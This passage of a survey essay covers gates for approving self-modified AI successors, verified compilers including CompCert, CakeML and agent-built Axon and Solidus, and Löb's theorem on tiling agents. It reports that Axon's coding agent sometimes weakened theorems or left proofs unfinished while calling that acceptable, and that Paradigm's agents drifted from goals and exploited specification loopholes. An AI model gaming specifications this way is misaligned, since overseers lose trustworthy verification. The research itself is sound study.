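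| Updates so far | Right within the time limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one task faster and breaks another. A gate that counts only tasks finished within the time limit registers the speedup but misses the loss, because the broken task was already too slow to count. After five updates, a system that could do every task slowly can do only half of them, even though each update improved its score. None of the programs in the series is designed to deceive the gate.

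Moser and colleagues designed the example to show that such a decline is possible, but it doesn't show how common such declines are. Something similar happened when Luu's agent tailored a program to one benchmark. In the ten-task example, a single test with a longer time limit would reveal the problem, so Moser and colleagues suggest using a short limit in every round and a longer one occasionally.

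### What it costs to demand proof

Moser and colleagues prove that any gate that requires a proof of improvement, in any fixed and sound proof system, misses infinitely many real improvements. This seems to support a pessimist's objection that a designer who allows only provably good successors will have to give up most of the good ones.

Proving that q is better than p includes proving that p does not answer 1. If p runs forever, this means proving that p never halts. No sound proof system can do this for every program that runs forever, because running a program while searching for such a proof would then solve the halting problem. So for any sound proof system, some program p never answers 1 but the system cannot prove it, and therefore cannot prove any successor better than p.

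In this example, however, every missing proof is about the old program. If the designer knows that p answers 0, then for any q that answers 1, the record of q's run is an easy proof. So there can be infinitely many missed improvements without any that a designer would want.

Safety is harder to prove than a single answer because it usually concerns all inputs. The program Q runs M for n steps. If M runs forever, Q always answers 0 and so never gives an odd answer, but for some such M nobody can prove this. A program that simply prints 0 gives the same answers and is trivial to prove safe, so the designer loses nothing by rejecting Q.

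The same approach works for more useful programs. Let S be any program, and let S′ run S, pass on its answer if it is even, and answer 0 if it is odd. S′ never gives an odd answer, and the proof doesn't depend on how S works. If S was already safe, S′ gives the same answers. So if a program can check each answer before releasing it and has a harmless answer to give instead, requiring a proof adds only the time for the check. A compiler can do this by using the unoptimized code whenever a sound validator fails to approve the optimized version, which keeps the compiler correct even if its optimizer has many bugs.

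Nobody knows how to write such a check for many of the dangers people worry about in AI. A program can easily tell whether a number is odd, but not whether a research plan will lead to a disaster ten years later. Refusing to act can also cause harm.

Even where the requirement is clear, the check may be too weak. Insisting on proof would have ruled out the speedups from Wei and colleagues' language model, because the available proof tools could not handle its output. This loss depends on the tools, not on Rice's theorem, and can shrink as the tools improve, as doubleAI's Maxwell suggests.

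### Limited risk over unlimited rounds

Without proof that each change is safe, small risks add up. If an AI proposes an unsafe successor in every round and the gate has a 1 percent chance of accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one within 100 rounds is 63 percent. Scrivens (2026) asks in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* whether a gate can keep the total risk finite and still accept an unlimited number of safe changes.

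Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change in round n, and aₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. The sum of all the δₙ should be finite and the sum of all the aₙ infinite. Scrivens proves that this is impossible for a gate that judges changes by measurements on which safe and unsafe ones overlap. In that case

aₙ ≤ C · δₙ^β,

where C and β are constants and β is below 1. If δₙ falls as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p above 1, which keeps the total risk finite, it is possible to choose β so that the sum of the aₙ is finite too.

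Suppose, for example, that the gate measures one number for each change. The number varies according to a bell curve, and safe changes average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. The designer wants the δₙ to add up to 1, which means that if every proposal were unsafe, the gate would accept one on average. Scrivens's formula for the best possible gate then gives these results:

| Rounds | Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted | Expected acceptances if every change is safe |
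|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 15 |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.55% | 28 |
| 50,000 | 0.002% | 0.094% | 47 |

A hundred times as many rounds bring only about three times as many acceptances.

Scrivens tested 18 classifiers, programs that learn from examples to tell safe changes from unsafe ones. The changes were to a small neural network, with 240 adjustable numbers, that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. None of the classifiers met both conditions. One accepted 42 percent of the safe changes and 37 percent of the unsafe ones, hardly better than chance. Another, which kept learning from new examples during the test, rejected every change after round 42.

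Scrivens's alternative is a gate that relies on geometry. Suppose the robot never comes closer to an obstacle than a distance m on a fixed list of test journeys, and that changing the network's parameters by a total distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. Then any change smaller than r = m/L leaves the robot clear of every obstacle on those journeys. In the experiment, m was 0.326 and L was estimated at 44.6, so r was about 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 small changes it received, and every one was safe. Each check took a hundredth of a millisecond, compared with 410 milliseconds for running the test journeys.

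This gate succeeds because it does not meet the impossibility theorem's main assumption. The theorem assumes that unsafe changes can occur wherever safe ones can, but every change within distance r is safe. The geometric gate is also a rule for accepting or rejecting changes, so the important difference is whether a gate can identify a region with no unsafe changes, not whether people call it a classifier or a verifier.

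The gate could accept changes forever without the network moving further than r from where it started, so an unlimited number of accepted changes does not mean unlimited improvement. In Scrivens's experiment, the best improvement within that distance was about 3 percent. To go further, the system has to stop, rerun the test journeys from its new position, and calculate a new m, L and r.

Ten such steps improved the robot's performance by 10.4 percent, but its smallest distance from an obstacle shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, because the fastest routes pass close to the obstacles. In a simulated robot arm without obstacles, the safety margin grew as performance improved. With obstacles, it fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and performance stopped improving after about six of the ten steps. In one of five runs of that experiment, the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes in 400 checks, probably because the estimate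 of L was too low.

Scrivens could calculate values of L that are certain to be high enough for networks with up to 17,408 parameters. By Scrivens's measurements, a network with 100 times as many parameters can change only about a twelfth as much at a time.

For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, L was again only an estimate. Scrivens trained about 1.3 million added parameters for 200 steps. The gate approved 158 steps by distance alone, and the other 42 passed a safety test of ten prompts. When Scrivens repeated the experiment with 50 prompts, 20 of the 49 models that took the test failed it. The final model scored 0.98 instead of 1.0 and counted as unsafe.

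## Verified compilers and the cost of proof

Scrivens could guarantee safety only for small changes to small neural networks. Compiler researchers have gone further by proving that some compilers are correct for every program they accept, and one of those compilers has compiled itself. But the proofs took years of expert work, which matters for any plan that requires a proof from each successor.

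### The correctness statement

A verified compiler has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as its input does. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as its inputs and outputs, in order, together with whether it finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, for example by reading outside a list. Let S be a source program, C a compiled program and B a behaviour. Then for all S, C and B,

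if Comp(S) = OK(C), S is safe, and C ⇓ B, then S ⇓ B.

Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler translates S into C without reporting an error. S is safe if it can never go wrong, and C ⇓ B means that C can run with behaviour B. If S is safe and compiles without error, then whatever the compiled program does, the source program could have done too.

A source program can have several behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler. *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". C allows either call to come first, so both "fg" and "gf" are correct outputs. The CompCert compiler always calls g first, so the compiled program can only print "gf", which the theorem permits.

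The condition that S is safe excludes programs like this one:

```
int t[2];
t[2] = 1;
```

The first line creates a list with two places, numbered 0 and 1. The second line writes to place 2, which doesn't exist. The theorem does not cover this program, so the compiled version might overwrite something else in memory. It might also do nothing, because a compiler can drop the second line if the program never reads t again.

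A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, just as a verifier that rejected everything would be sound. Leroy leaves it to ordinary testing to show that the compiler accepts the programs people want to compile.

### CompCert

Leroy's team proved a theorem of this kind for CompCert, a compiler for most of C. They used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. In 2009 CompCert had 14 passes. The team proved each one separately, because running two passes in sequence preserves behaviour if each pass does. A new pass therefore needs only its own proof, which took 1,500 to 3,000 lines including the specification.

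The proof for a pass compares the program before and after it, one step at a time. For example, register allocation assigns each variable either to one of the processor's few registers or to a place in memory. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define when the two versions match. Here they must be at the same point in the program, with the same contents in memory, and every variable that the program will use again must have its value in its assigned place.
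2. Show that the two versions match at the start.
3. Show, for every kind of instruction, that if the versions match and the old one takes a step, the new one can take a step with the same inputs and outputs, after which they match again.

By induction, the versions match for as long as the program runs, even if it never stops. The definition of a match must cover only values the program "will use again", because two variables often share a register when the program never needs both values at once. A stricter definition would make step 3 false.

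Assigning registers well is hard, so the CompCert team used unverified code for it. The only part they proved correct here is a short program that checks the result, a form of translation validation. If the check fails, CompCert stops with an error.

| | 2009 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 14 | 20 |
| Lines of Coq | 42,000 | 100,000 |
| Work (person-years) | 3 | 6 |
| Compiled code compared with GCC at -O1 | 7% slower | 10% slower |
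| Compared with GCC at -O2 | 12% slower | 15% slower |
| Compared with GCC at -O3 | | 20% slower |

The two sets of speeds come from different test programs and different versions of GCC, so they don't show that CompCert fell behind. But doubling the work did not visibly narrow the gap with GCC. Much of that work went into handling more of C and more kinds of processor, and in 2016 CompCert still had no loop optimizations. Leroy described the 2009 version's methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s. Only 14 percent of its lines were the compiler itself, and 76 percent were proof.

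The proof made programs faster for some users. Makers of safety-critical software often turn optimization off because they don't trust it, and CompCert's code ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code. Official acceptance of this use has taken a long time. The CompCert project reports that in March 2026 the compiler qualified for use on a flight computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a particular compiler towards certification.

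CompCert cannot compile itself, because it compiles C but is written in Coq's own language so that its developers could reason about it directly in Coq. To run it, they have Coq translate it into OCaml, then use an ordinary OCaml compiler to produce machine code. Neither translation had a proof, and a bug in either could make CompCert miscompile programs despite its correctness theorem. In 2009 Leroy hoped to replace both with verified translations that would end in CompCert's own later passes. *Misquoted No More* (2026) surveys more recent work in this direction, including a verified compiler from Coq's language to one of OCaml's intermediate languages. The OCaml compiler would still have to translate that intermediate language into machine code without a proof.

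### Csmith looks for bugs

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Regehr et al., 2011) measured how much difference such a proof makes in practice. The team wrote a tool called Csmith that generates random C programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled every program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the numbers. If one compiler's number differed from the others, that compiler was probably wrong.

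This works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of choices it leaves to the compiler, and most of Csmith's complexity comes from avoiding them.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. For example, the version of GCC in one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned "true". Twenty-three of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared even with optimization turned off.

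CompCert had bugs too, but in different places. Csmith found six miscompilations in the first part of the compiler, which had no proof. In one, CompCert's code returned "false" for −1 <= (1 && x), which is always true because the right-hand side is always 0 or 1. Two other bugs occurred because the specification omitted a size limit on a number inside a PowerPC instruction. CompCert put −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can hold nothing below −32,768. The assembler, the separate program that turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the result.

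Most optimization happens in a compiler's middle passes. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested, but none in CompCert. After the bug reports, Leroy extended the proof to more of CompCert's front end. The researchers then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no miscompilation. Csmith's programs had no strings, recursion or floating-point numbers, so the test provides little evidence about those features. For the rest of C, it is good evidence that the proof removed bugs from the parts it covered.

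### CakeML compiles itself inside the prover

CakeML is both a programming language, closely related to Standard ML, and a verified compiler for it. Its developers wrote the compiler in the logic of HOL4, another proof assistant. They then had the compiler compile itself without leaving HOL4, which Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, describes as the first bootstrap of a verified compiler entirely inside a proof assistant. It works like this:

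1. The developers define the compiler as a mathematical function, *compile*. They prove that for every CakeML program it translates, the machine code behaves as the program does, except that it may run out of memory.
2. A tool translates this function into a CakeML program, *compile_prog*. It also produces a proof that the program computes the same function.
3. HOL4 evaluates *compile* on *compile_prog*. It does so by logical inference, one small step after another, so the result is itself a theorem: *compile*(*compile_prog*) = *cake_code*, where *cake_code* is a particular list of bytes.
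4. The theorem from step 1 covers every program, including *compile_prog*. So *cake_code* behaves as *compile_prog* does, and *compile_prog* computes *compile*.

Together, these steps prove that a particular file of machine code is a correct compiler, except that it may run out of memory. CompCert has no such theorem about its machine code, because its proof doesn't cover the two translations that produce that code.

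Evaluating a program by logical inference is very slow. *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) reports that step 2 took about 9 hours and step 3 took 24 to 30. Each new pass lengthens step 3 because HOL4 has to both run the pass and compile the pass's own code. To keep the time reasonable, the developers made inlining less aggressive during the bootstrap and compiled many functions in parallel. They also ran register allocation outside HOL4 and had HOL4 check the results, so the final theorem needs no extra assumption.

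The loop does not include the prover. HOL4 is written in ML, but according to *Metamath Zero* (2019), CakeML's version of the language could not run it. The developers had built a simpler prover in CakeML, but it could not check many of the methods used in the compiler's proof.

### What the new copy inherits

CakeML is the closest existing example of a program that builds a successor with a proof. The guarantee should carry over from *cake_code* to every later copy, by Chlipala's induction argument. Tan and colleagues applied the correctness theorem only once, to get *cake_code* itself. They could also have applied it to the programs that *cake_code* compiles, but they thought this would add little because they had no formal description of the linker and loader, which put the finished program together and place it in memory.

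The same theorem shows that *cake_code* is no more capable than the compiler that produced it. It runs much faster than evaluation inside HOL4, but it computes the same function, *compile*, so with the same settings it gives the same output for every program.

The CakeML developers built a more capable successor to their first compiler, but it required a great deal of new proof. The first version used a simple intermediate language and did little optimization. For the second, they rewrote almost everything after parsing and type checking, using 12 intermediate languages and adding many optimizations. They kept the proofs for parsing and type checking but had to write new ones for the rest, and they chose the new compiler's structure partly to make those proofs manageable. Tan and colleagues think that verifying a compiler designed without verification in mind would take a prohibitive amount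 of work.

The cost of proving an improved compiler therefore depends on how much of the old design survives.

### Compilers that AI agents tried to prove

AI agents can now write many of these proofs, though they don't always succeed. In 2026 the research organization Basis had four agents work for 14 days on a verified compiler from JavaScript to WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers run. The agents wrote over 90,000 lines in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant, but failed to complete the compiler. CompCert's developers had written about as many lines of Coq by 2016, so the number of lines was a poor measure of progress.

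Three other projects that year had more limited goals and reached them. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, a compiler that an agent wrote under Rinard's supervision. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes Radix, a small language that Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had agents build. The cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm is building Solidus, a compiler for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* reports on the compiler's first half.

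| Project | Work | What the agents proved |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | 4 agents, 14 days | no complete compiler |
| Axon | one person with a coding agent, 34 days | translation of a small language into ARM assembly |
| Radix | 10 agents, one weekend | an interpreter and five optimizations |
| Solidus | about 1,700 hours of agent time, roughly $150,000 | translation of an intermediate language into blockchain code |

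Axon's language resembles an early Fortran. It has numbers, lists, loops and conditions, but a program can't define its own procedures. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, wrote the compiler, the proofs and even the formal definition of the language. The theorems guarantee that the assembly program does only what the source program could do, and that Axon compiles every well-formed program, which rules out a compiler that rejects everything.

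Axon's optimizing passes have no correctness proofs. Each pass must produce a certificate, a list of facts that relate the old program to the new one, and a verified checker discards the optimization if the certificate fails the check. An early pass incorrectly treated any variable that a loop sets to a constant as having that value throughout the loop. This fails when the loop sets the variable to two different constants. The checker rejected the optimization in those cases, and the pass could still be used safely on ordinary loops.

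Proof and testing caught different mistakes. One proof failed until the agent fixed a case in which the compiler produced no code for copying a fractional number from memory to a register. A test revealed that Axon was using a register that Apple's operating system reserves. The proof could easily have missed this, because its model covered the processor but not Apple's rules.

The Radix agents were all copies of Claude, and each played an expert. "Xavier Leroy" was in charge of verification strategy, and "John Regehr" looked for edge cases. They proved 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines. One of their optimizations replaces e + 0 with e when e is a whole number of the right type. It does not replace e × 0 with 0, because calculating e might fail, for instance by reading outside a list, and the replacement would hide that failure. The optimizations turn Radix programs into other Radix programs,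 so the theorems don't cover machine code.

Solidus will eventually compile Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts. So far the agents have verified the second half of the compiler, which starts from an intermediate language called Yul. They proved that the compiled program gives the same outputs as the Yul program for every input, leaving aside details such as memory layout and execution fees. The first half, from Solidity to Yul, doesn't exist yet, partly because Solidity has no formal definition to base a proof on. In Paradigm's tests, the verified half produces almost three times as much code as the standard compiler.

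### Which costs fell

Axon has about 38,000 lines of Lean, or about 1,100 per day of the project. The first version of CompCert came to about 38 lines per person per day. By that crude measure, the agent was about 30 times as fast. But Leroy's team was verifying a compiler for a much larger language and had to work out how to do it, while Rinard notes that the agent had almost certainly seen earlier verified compilers in its training data.

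The proofs themselves did not get shorter. They make up 81 percent of Axon's code, compared with 76 percent of CompCert's in 2009.

Other projects report large time savings. A 2026 talk by the Lean developers describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to help verify the borrow checker of Move, another smart contract language. A borrow checker is the part of a compiler that checks how a program shares access to its data. The verification took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, making it roughly four or five times as fast. Sergey still had to supply the new proof strategies.

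In another project from the talk, an AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. That theorem would also hold if the library did no compression, so the usual tests are still needed to show that files get smaller.

Deciding what to prove remained difficult. When Axon's agent got stuck, it sometimes weakened a theorem's conclusion, added assumptions, or left part of the proof unfinished and explained why that was acceptable. Lean flags an unfinished proof, but it accepts a correct proof of a weaker theorem. The agent also wasted time trying to prove false theorems when the solution was to add a check elsewhere in the compiler.

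Paradigm had similar trouble. Its staff did not read or write any of Solidus's code, but they had to judge which changes to the specification were acceptable, because agents given that job tended to drift from the goal or exploit loopholes. The agents also spent days trying to prove that the original and compiled programs agree in every state of one detailed model of the outside world. The staff suggested proving that the programs agree whatever the outside world does, provided it responds to the same call in the same way. This stronger claim was easier to prove because the details of the model no longer mattered.

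Rinard reports that the agent spent the overwhelming majority of its working time searching for proofs. New features usually came long before their proofs, and Axon was unverified for most of the project. If every new version had needed a finished proof before work on the next could start, the search for proofs would have determined how quickly new versions appeared.

Axon's certificate checker avoids this delay for optimizations. When Rinard asked the agent to look for ways to improve the compiled code, it suggested a new rule for choosing which values to move out of registers when they don't all fit. The rule made some programs up to 1.85 times as fast. The agent wrote it in minutes and finished testing it within an hour. The rule needed no new proof because the checker examines each register assignment, not the rule that produced it.

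Paradigm has opened a contest to get the same benefit from strangers. Anyone can submit a new version of Solidus's verified half, as long as it performs better and comes with a proof of the same theorem. Paradigm expects some entries to exploit gaps in the specification, and hopes the contest will expose those gaps. The contest is a working example of a gate that requires both a proof of correctness and a measured improvement. The feedback is still weak, because Solidus can't compile Lean, the language it is written in. A better Solidus therefore doesn't speed up the search for the next one.

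## Trusting a successor that finds its own proofs

Paradigm's contest requires a proof about each new version of Solidus, and Lean can check that proof before anyone runs the compiler. From then on the compiler only translates programs, but a successor AI would keep making decisions, including about what to build next, and it might base them on proofs it finds later. The AI that builds it has to approve those decisions in advance.

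An AI can't rely on predicting everything its successor will do, because if it could make those predictions, it would gain little by building the successor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes this point from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff and calls it the Vingean principle. The AI's trust therefore has to rest on general reasoning about what the successor is like.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The simplest design fails because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955.

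### Löb's theorem

Let T be a consistent proof system that can describe its own proofs, as the logics of HOL4 and Lean can. Checking a proof is a computation, so T can reason about what T proves, just as it can reason about any other program. We might hope that T could prove, for every statement φ,

if T proves φ, then φ is true.

Löb's theorem states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T also proves φ. For example, T can prove "if T proves that 2 + 2 = 4, then 2 + 2 = 4", because it can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. It cannot prove the same thing about 2 + 2 = 5, because that would amount to proving that T never proves 2 + 2 = 5, and therefore that T is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

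To prove Löb's theorem, suppose that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Let L be a sentence that means "if T proves L, then φ". Like the program P in Strachey's proof, L refers to itself.

1. If T proves L, then T can also check that proof, so it proves "T proves L". Together with L, this gives φ. So if T proves L, T proves φ.
2. Step 1 uses only simple facts about T's proofs, so T can follow the argument too. T therefore proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
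3. By assumption, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then φ".
4. That sentence is L, so T has proved L.
5. By step 1, T proves φ.

The argument needs so few assumptions that it also applies outside mathematics. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences like L. Game theorists, computer scientists and philosophers use these logics to model agents. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid the problem.

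### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent A takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A considers building B, which follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

1. Before building B, A must prove in T that everything B does will be safe.
2. From B's code, A can prove that B takes an action b only if T proves "b is safe".
3. So for every action b that B might take, A needs to prove that if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
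4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only for actions that T already proves safe.

A could instead try to show that B will never take any of the other actions. But if B avoids an unsafe action only because it lacks a proof that the action is safe, A has to prove that no proof in T shows that action to be safe. This would again require T to prove its own consistency.

The same difficulty affects a machine that edits its own code. Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine cannot even affirm that its existing reasoning is sound.

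The obvious repair is to give the parent a stronger system. Let T₀ be the original system, and let T₁ be T₀ with an added axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁ can then approve one that uses T₀, but the chain soon ends:

| Agent | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | T₃ | B, which uses T₂ |
| B | T₂ | C, which uses T₁ |
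| C | T₁ | D, which uses T₀ |
| D | T₀ | none that relies on T₀ |

Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand generations, but every successor would still have a weaker proof system than its parent. However, Weaver reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to build an endless chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's proof system falls below a chosen strength.

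Weaver also describes a simpler solution, which is to forbid B to act and have it only search for proofs. A checks each proof and decides what to do, so it doesn't have to trust B, just as the recipient of proof-carrying code doesn't have to trust the code's author. For a machine that edits itself, the equivalent is to put some of its code off limits. But because A still decides every action, the part of the system that makes decisions never improves.

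### Why CakeML avoids the obstacle

CakeML could produce a verified copy of itself because its correctness theorem is about what a program outputs. The finished compiler does not use HOL4, so the theorem does not need to cover whether HOL4's proofs are reliable. People who use the compiler have to trust HOL4, but verifying the compiler does not require a proof in HOL4 that HOL4 itself is reliable.

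A different compiler could run into the obstacle if it had a pass that replaces a piece of code whenever it finds a HOL4 proof that the replacement is equivalent. To verify this pass, HOL4 would have to prove that any two programs it proves equivalent really are equivalent. In particular, it would have to prove that it will never prove a program that prints 0 equivalent to one that prints 1, which again means proving its own consistency.

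Axon's optimizing passes also rely on proofs of a sort, but these certificates are written in a much more limited language than Lean's, so Lean can prove that the certificate checker is sound. The searching compiler that Chlipala proposes could use the same method, and it would miss only optimizations that are too hard to justify in the limited language.

### One proof system for every generation

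Chlipala's own answer to the Löbian obstacle is to choose one proof system at the start and keep it forever. Each new version must come with a proof in that system, or at least a proof that such a proof exists. No generation has to invent a new system or prove the old one consistent.

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) tests a rule of this kind on a toy problem. A program must decide whether to take some chocolate and whether to accept a given program Y as its successor. The designer wants every program in the chain to take the chocolate.

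In Payor's first attempt, a program is good if it and all its later successors will take the chocolate. Payor's program accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. The program can't accept a copy of itself, because T would have to prove that T never proves a chocolate-refusing program to be good, and it cannot prove this.

The second attempt redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves good. The program takes the chocolate and still accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good, so it meets both conditions by design. T can easily prove that the program is good, so the program accepts a copy of itself.

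This definition of "good" refers to itself, and a reader worried that it might have many solutions, so that programs using different ones would distrust each other. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

But T has proved only that the first program takes the chocolate and that T will have a proof about the second, not that the whole chain will take it. To conclude that the second program takes the chocolate, someone has to accept that what T proves is true. The same step is necessary for every later program.

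The fixed system thus avoids the obstacle only by requiring the designer to trust T from the start. This works well for a designer, because one assumption covers every generation and people who use HOL4 or Lean already make a similar one. It is less satisfactory for an AI meant to judge its successors by the outcome. Such an AI can prove that each successor will come with a proof, but not that the proofs guarantee the outcome, so the designer has to build in the rule of accepting successors that come with proofs. A fixed system also excludes any successor whose safety only a stronger system could prove.

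The second half of Chlipala's rule, which allows a proof that a proof exists, needs more care. If T proves that a proof exists, concluding that there is one requires trusting T. Payor's program rejects any successor that accepts others on the basis of such a proof.

Limiting the length of proofs would help. For any fixed length, T can prove that if φ has a proof no longer than that, then φ is true. In principle, this can be done by checking every proof up to that length, although there would be far too many to write out. Like the time limits that Moser and colleagues put on their searcher, a fixed bound removes the paradox but doesn't settle how much computation is needed.

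### Milawa's eleven checkers

The designer could avoid the issue by demanding the full proof every time, but full proofs can be enormous. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe a prover that deals with this by replacing its own proof checker. The first checker accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step. A command called *switch* installs a new checker, provided that the current one has accepted a proof of the following claim:

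whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, the first checker would accept some proof of the same formula.

Milawa goes through 11 checkers in this way. Level 2 adds 26 simple rules of logic. One of them regroups statements joined by "or", which takes eight steps at Level 1 and one at Level 2. The last checker is itself a theorem prover, and one step of its proofs can stand for a series of automatic methods.

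Davis and Myreen built the same moderately difficult proof for each level. Milawa is written in Lisp, which stores data as pairs, so they measured each proof's size in pairs.

| Level | New steps that the checker accepts | Size of proof (million pairs) | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | basic steps only | over 25 GB, never finished | |
| 2 | simple rules of logic | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 1.5 hours |
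| 6 | splitting a problem into cases | 426 | 46 minutes |
| 9 | replacing terms by equal ones | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | all of Milawa's remaining methods | 27 | 3 minutes |

The intermediate levels were necessary because the proof for the last checker was too large to build at Level 1 or Level 2. Even the proof justifying Level 2 was 1.7 GB, and early in the project there were serious doubts that it would be practical. The whole series contains 13,563 theorems and takes five days to run.

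Each new checker made it practical to verify a more powerful one, so Milawa is a rare case of recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, with a proof at every step. But people planned the proofs and chose the rules for each level, and the series ended once it included all the methods they had written. The gain was also only in convenience, since Level 1 could prove everything Level 11 can if it had unlimited time and memory.

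Löb's theorem does not prevent any of this, because each claim only compares one checker with another, without asserting that the first checker is right. The project's page, *Milawa*, calls the prover "self-verifying" because the final prover found the proofs that the first checker then accepted. The project relies on mathematicians to check the first checker by reading it.

Davis and Myreen replaced that reading with a HOL4 proof that Milawa's logic is sound, that its 1,700-line core follows that logic, and that the machine code runs the core correctly. So Milawa will never prove a false statement, however anyone uses the *switch* command. HOL4 can prove this because its logic is stronger than Milawa's. Moving from one checker to the next therefore means accepting a proof that a proof exists, as Chlipala's rule allows. The necessary trust comes from HOL4, which is outside the chain.

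### Trusting HOL from a stronger system

For HOL4's own logic, HOL, the outside system has to be stronger still. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, built a tool in HOL4 that proves statements of the form "if HOL proves φ, then φ". HOL alone can't do this in general, so they added the assumption that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite size so great that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove any set has it.

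The assumption let them build a model of HOL inside HOL, meaning a collection of mathematical objects that obeys HOL's rules. Everything HOL proves is true in the model. They also showed how to ensure that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it, so if HOL proves φ, then φ is also true outside the model.

This is the obvious repair again, with HOL as T₀ and the large cardinal as the extra axiom. One such cardinal supports one step of trust. Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals to extend the method to model polymorphism, a technique meant for systems that replace themselves. Many set theorists expect these assumptions to be consistent, but nobody can prove it from the usual axioms. The parent therefore needs a stronger assumption to approve its successor than the successor needs for its own proofs.

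*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, gives the reason for writing software. Fallenstein thought that researchers who worked only on the theory might misjudge where the engineering would be difficult. Problems did turn up that the theory had not suggested. The most important came from a feature of HOL that lets one theorem cover many types of object. The next planned step was to build toy models of agents inside HOL.

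### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that acts on probabilities might escape it. Demski and colleagues credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that such an agent would trust its successors. They sketch some results of that kind. They say an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self given the chance.

Their simplest result is about an agent that chooses its whole plan at once, for every situation it might meet. If a plan's success depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, then a plan that includes rewriting itself is no better than one with the same behaviour and no rewriting, so the agent never has a reason to prefer the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because nobody could build a powerful agent that settles everything in one calculation. Such an agent also never has to judge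 a later self whose decisions it cannot foresee.

An agent that makes one decision at a time is more realistic, but it may have good reason to distrust itself. In one of their examples, the agent must press a red or a green button on two occasions, and the experimenter erases its memory in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it has more than a two-thirds chance of choosing red on the other occasion, red is the better bet. It would do better by rewriting itself to press green both times.

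To exclude such cases, Demski and colleagues first assume that whatever is best for the agent overall also looks best one decision at a time. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself, and then look for weaker ones.

Another approach Payor discusses is logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. It learns to defer to its own later probabilities. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability of 70 percent, it assigns about 70 percent now. But this is guaranteed only in the long run. Like Blum's speed-up theorem, the guarantee allows any finite number of exceptions, which could include every decision that matters.

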